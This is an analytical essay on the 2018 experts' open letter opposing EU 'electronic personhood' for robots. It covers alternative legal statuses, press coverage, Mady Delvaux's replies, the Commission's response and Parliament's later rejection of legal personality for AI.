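A counterexample to the signatories' argument must be a form of legal personality that they overlooked. Mocanu (2022) discusses one candidate in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, the German concept of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An entity with this status can do only what specific legal rules allow. German courts have applied it to the unborn and to companies that are still being founded. Legislators have to justify each right they add, instead of justifying each right they withhold, as they must with full personality. A robot that can hold money to pay for damage therefore gets no claim to a salary. Even if the concept is safe for machines, it is not safe for people, since the Nazi regime used it to strip Jews of their rights. Mocanu goes further and treats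 personality as a gradient that depends on the kind of rights an entity has as well as their number.

Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor describe how such a status might develop in *A Conceptual Framework for Legal Personality and Its Application to AI* (2021). The law could first recognise the contracts that an AI system makes as binding on its owner or user. It could then limit that person's liability, for contracts and for harm, to the resources they have committed to the system. At that point the system would be close to a legal person. They want legislators to decide this, because AI systems are too new and too different for judges to reach that result by analogy. Mocanu later endorsed this route in *Degrees of AI Personhood*, with technical certification and possibly compulsory insurance. Critics could still object that owners would spend less on safety if their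 liability were capped.

The table compares these alternatives with the letter's three models.

| Arrangement | The robot's own legal position | Human involvement | In the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural person | Human rights and duties | None required | Yes |
| Legal entity | Rights and duties like a company's | People who represent and direct it | Yes |
| Trust | None, as the trustee holds the assets | A trustee | Yes |
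| *Peculium* | Can do business but is not a person | An owner who supplies the money | No |
| LLC without members | None, but it controls a company that has rights | A founder, who withdraws | No |
| Partial legal capacity | Only the capacities that legislators list | Whatever the law requires | No |

The signatories might reply that partial capacity is only a reduced version of the natural person or the company, and so falls under (a) or (b). The argument by elimination still fails, because those sub-arguments do not rule out a reduced version. A reduced version of the natural person need not include dignity or citizenship, and a reduced version of the company can have a human representative.

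Bertolini and Episcopo offer a better way to decide. They first ask whether anything in the nature of today's machines obliges the law to treat them as persons, and conclude that nothing does. A robot can choose how to reach a goal, but people set the goal. It does not understand right and wrong, and the threat of a penalty cannot deter it because it does not fear punishment. On this point they agree with the letter. But legislators also create legal persons because it is useful, as they did with companies. So they would take one class of machine at a time and ask whether personality would simplify legal relations, make the machine and the people with an interest in it easier to trace, or keep certain assets separate, and whether it would do so better than other tools. Their example is trading software on capital markets, where registration could show what each program is allowed to do and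 whom it represents.

The letter does not answer that kind of case, because nothing in (a), (b) or (c) concerns the purpose of a particular status. However, Bertolini and Episcopo do not show that trading software needs personality as well as a register, and they accept that other tools could often achieve the same result for liability. The signatories wrote that a robot's status "can't" derive from any of their three models. Their case would have been stronger if they had argued, as *From Slaves to Synths?* does, that it shouldn't derive from them for now.

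## Press coverage, supporters' replies and what the EU decided

Delcker first reported the letter in Politico on 11 April 2018, a day before the signatories planned to publish it. Delcker spoke to both sides and explained that supporters wanted robots to have a status like a company's, without human rights. Even this careful story slightly overstated Parliament's request. Delcker wrote that the legal affairs committee had "recommended the idea" of electronic personalities, and in the line under the headline, the experts warned against "adopting" a proposal that nobody had yet turned into a bill.

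### From a request for a study to "robot rights"

Other outlets exaggerated more over the following days. The Irish Times described a proposal to create a special status that would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot, although Parliament had not said that owners or manufacturers would stop being liable. Cuddy's Euronews story, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, opened with "plans to grant robots legal status". Gizmodo's opening paragraphs, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Experts Sign Open Letter Slamming Europe's Proposal to Recognize Robots*, said "the EU" believed the measure would make liability easier to settle, and reported critics' fears about what "the law" would do. There was no such law, and the Commission, which would have had to propose one, had not endorsed the idea. Daily Sabah said that Parliament had approved the proposal and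 that experts thought giving rights to autonomous technology was a step in the wrong direction.

The signatories were partly responsible for this coverage. They quoted only paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, and their first argument against electronic personhood concerned a robot's supposed human rights. A reporter who had read the letter but not the resolution could easily conclude that someone in Brussels wanted to give robots rights.

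Press coverage had also focused on personhood a year earlier, before the letter. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, complained that most headlines had been about personhood when the report had much else to recommend it, including a code of ethics for engineers and a European robotics agency. He called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", which is the letter's main argument, but could see why Parliament had raised the question. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* suggests that readers find it more fun to worry about murderous computers from films than about robot insurance. Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* (February 2017), however, accurately reported that MEPs had asked policymakers to consider the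 status, and explained the rest of the liability scheme.

One widely repeated quotation is doubtful. Cuddy quotes the letter as saying that an electronic person would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", but these words are not in the text in UP' Magazine, where the signatories call legal personality "inappropriate". Daily Sabah has the same quotation. Most of its other quotations also appear in Cuddy's story, but one about remuneration and citizenship does not, so its writer may have seen the letter too. The phrase may come from another English version, or from something published alongside the letter. "Inappropriate" is therefore safer to quote.

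### Delvaux's reply

Mady Delvaux answered in a press release on Friday 13 April, which Hansens reported for Agence Europe in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She said that her report did not call for creating a legal status and only asked the Commission to study what one would imply. That is correct, but Parliament wanted the study to be part of the impact assessment for a law that it did request, so the Commission could have put the status into that law if it liked the idea. The signatories therefore had a reason to object early, even if they described the request badly.

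Delvaux was also right that Parliament never intended to give robots human rights. The only thing paragraph 59(f) would definitely attach to the new status is a duty to pay for damage. Her 2016 draft had made the misunderstanding easier because it included the phrase "specific rights and obligations". The text she was defending in 2018 was milder than that draft.

She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, and was all the more surprised because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. Her complaint is reasonable given that the letter quotes only one option out of six, but it is unfair to Nathalie Nevejans, who had assessed the whole draft for the legal affairs committee. Nevejans had rejected electronic personhood then, so it is hardly surprising that she rejected it again after Parliament kept it.

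Finally, Delvaux cited paragraph 53 of her report and said that she personally preferred the risk management approach, which holds liable whoever is best placed to prevent a risk. But as Out-Law reported, the resolution offers strict liability and risk management as alternatives, and Parliament left the Commission to choose.

In the invented case of the care robot that learned a dangerous lift, a court using the risk management approach would ask whether the manufacturer could have restricted what the robot was able to learn, or whether the care home could have noticed the new lift and stopped it. One of them would then pay, so there would be little need for an electronic person. But the resident may need a good deal of evidence about the robot to show which of them was better placed to prevent the danger, and a lack of evidence was already part of her problem. Strict liability for a party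 named in advance would be easier for her.

In her interview with Leaders League, published on 19 April, Delvaux repeated that a robot "is and will remain a machine" and that the electronic personality was one possibility among others. She also wanted compulsory insurance and a single set of EU rules, without which a driver might have to stop an autonomous car at the border. She had hoped for a legislative proposal before Parliament's term ended in 2019, but expected no more than an announcement on 25 April.

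She had been just as tentative with Delcker, saying she was not sure the status was a good idea and that Parliament might conclude it was not. She said her main aim had been to start a public debate. So although she was the politician most closely associated with electronic personhood, she was defending her right to ask about it. She agreed with the signatories that people should pay for what robots do but, unlike them, was "more and more convinced" that existing law could not cope with self-learning machines.

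Konstantinos Amoiridis defended electronic personhood more directly on Maastricht University's law blog. Amoiridis suggested a largely symbolic status that would combine the responsibilities of producers, users and others, with a public register naming them. The machine's earnings would pay for any damage. The register is useful but could exist without the status, and a care robot or a vacuum cleaner has no earnings.

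### The Utrecht seminar

The letter also led researchers at Utrecht University to hold a seminar on the legal status of robots on 28 May 2018. Sybe de Vries doubted whether the EU had the power to create such a status, but otherwise the main difficulty was deciding which robots would qualify. Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world "independently of external control or influence". The RENFORCE Blog writer asked how anyone could tell that a computer was taking a decision. One might say that even the Game of Life takes decisions, although it is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules. The writer also asked how a robot could be free of external influence if somebody had to build it.

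Read literally, Parliament's definition covers either no machines or far too many. This is a good objection to the drafting, but it does not defeat the idea, because legislators can list the types of machine they mean, as they do for vehicles that need insurance. Delvaux had acknowledged the problem in her interview, where she asked how one definition could cover a vacuum cleaner, a car and an algorithm. She had left the answer to the Commission.

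Two other speakers, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning, said people could still trace the human involvement in what a robot does. This supports the letter's claim about liability, but only while it remains true. Cedric Ryngaert discussed autonomous weapons, where it is unclear whether designers and operators would be held responsible for unintended harm to civilians. The writer thought safety rules for such machines were more urgent than their legal status.

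The writer also objected that responsibility and damage are bound up with human morality and feeling and cannot easily be transferred to a robot. That is true of blame, but less clearly true of a duty to pay compensation, which companies have without feeling anything. The writer's main reason for signing the letter was that Parliament had not studied robotics enough, which is slightly odd, since Parliament had asked for more study.

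### What the Commission decided

The Commission had shown little interest in electronic personhood when Parliament debated the resolution in February 2017. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, listed EU laws that already applied to robots, such as those on machinery and data protection. He said that the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems, and he accepted that complex digital technology makes it particularly difficult to determine who is liable. He does not mention electronic personhood in The Parliament Magazine's summary of the debate. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion, objected that electronic personhood would shift responsibility away from the people who use robots, and made the same complaint about strict liability.

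On 25 April 2018, the European Commission set out its policy in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. It acknowledged Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" and agreed that autonomous decision-making was a reason to consider whether the rules on safety and liability were still suitable. It promised guidance on the product liability directive and a report on gaps in the law, both by mid-2019, and an expert group to help. The paper's section on legal questions does not mention electronic personality.

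By the time of the press conference, journalists were asking about human rights for robots. Embling (2018), in *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*, reports that somebody asked Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for the digital single market, whether robots would take over in Brussels and have human rights. Ansip said that a robot was cleaning his apartment as he spoke and that he did not think his vacuum cleaner needed human rights. He added that perhaps the journalists thought it would do his job better than he did, "but I don't think it will happen".

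Science|Business' *EU to boost artificial intelligence research spend to €1.5B* presents the last few words of Ansip's remark as his answer to whether advanced robots would gain legal personhood. In the longer quotation that Embling gives, Ansip is plainly talking about losing his job to a vacuum cleaner, so citing the remark as the Commission's rejection of electronic persons is risky. According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the industry commissioner, said that robots would never be treated as humans, and Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, said that humans would stay in command. Neither remark rules out giving robots a legal status like a company's. The European consumer organisation BEUC was disappointed because it had wanted more concrete action on liability and safety.

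### Later advice and Parliament's change of mind

The Commission's advisers rejected the idea more clearly. In June 2019 its high-level expert group on AI urged policymakers not to create legal personality for AI systems or robots. The group considered the idea incompatible with human responsibility and saw a moral hazard in it, meaning people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Later that year, the separate group on liability also found legal personality unnecessary. In *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*, the specialist news service Agence Europe expected the Commission to "turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's calls for a legal personality for robots. It was still describing Parliament's request for a study as a call for the status itself.

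Parliament then dropped the idea in a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, which stated that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. Parliament still thought that tracing harm back to a particular human decision could be very difficult or even impossible, but it now wanted to deal with this by making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable. This is close to the approach that Delvaux had said in 2018 she preferred. Parliament thus agreed with the signatories about electronic persons but did not accept their claim that the difficulty of proof was imaginary.

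### Whether the letter made a difference

Parliament adopted the final version of its text 14 months before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused the most important change, the rewording of the draft. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* attributes that rewording to a backlash from experts.

The secretariat of COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, objected to paragraph 59(f) before the letter appeared, when the Commission consulted the public on product liability. The Maastricht post is therefore wrong to suggest that the letter was the first objection. The secretariat argued that responsibility requires freedom, which is more than autonomy, and that personality for robots might open the way to a full range of rights. It also opposed putting robots under the rules for animals, because this would move them towards "the living".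 It shared the signatories' confidence in existing liability law.

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, through which employers, trade unions and other groups advise the EU, opposed any legal status for robots in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), adopted by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The opinion gives the moral hazard argument that Nevejans and Noel Sharkey later made to the press. The Commission cited both the opinion and Parliament's resolution in its 2018 strategy.

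The Commission's own ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, followed with their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* on 9 March 2018, weeks before the letter. They wrote that moral responsibility "in whatever sense" cannot be shifted to autonomous technology, and they counted liability for damages as one of those senses. They did not mention electronic persons, but their principle rules them out. The principle is also too broad, because a company can owe damages whether or not it is capable of moral responsibility. The Commission cited this statement as well.

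The Commission would probably have left legal personality for robots out of its strategy even without the letter. Nevejans feared that the strategy might include it, but she gave no evidence for this in her call for signatures. A draft had already leaked to the press, and according to Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy*, the legal issues in it included safety, liability, transparency and access to data. An earlier draft that contained electronic personality would be evidence that the letter changed the strategy, but none has come to light.

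The letter made the dispute more visible. It combined scattered objections into a single statement that newspapers could report and later advisers could cite, as the liability group did. Raja Chatila, who signed the letter, and Catelijne Muller, who drafted the Economic and Social Committee's opinion, also carried their views into official work as members of the high-level group that advised against legal personality in 2019. It would be hard to separate the letter's influence on that advice from theirs.

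### The question in 2025 and 2026

The law has not moved towards electronic persons since. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, which Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard published in November 2025, finds that AI systems are objects rather than persons everywhere the law has ruled on their status. Much like the signatories, they think today's disputes over liability and copyright may be manageable on that basis. They are less confident about the future, because people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, and neither is possible with an object.

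They also distinguish two kinds of legal person that they think the debate often confuses. The law creates companies and can abolish them, whereas it recognises human beings because of what they are. The status proposed in paragraph 59(f) is of the first kind. A claim to personhood for a sufficiently advanced and distinct AI system could be of the second kind, and whether to accept it would depend on the nature of the system rather than on who pays for accidents.

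*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) takes the more practical route of using existing forms of organisation to fill particular gaps in responsibility, while keeping humans accountable. It cites Bertolini for four reasons why the 2017 proposal failed: its scope was too broad, it had too few safeguards for accountability, industry opposed it as a source of legal uncertainty, and it lacked detail on how it would work. These reasons are plausible, but the paper also claims that the opposition was practical, not philosophical. That is wrong about the bishops' secretariat, the Commission's ethics advisers and Nevejans, who also objected on principle.
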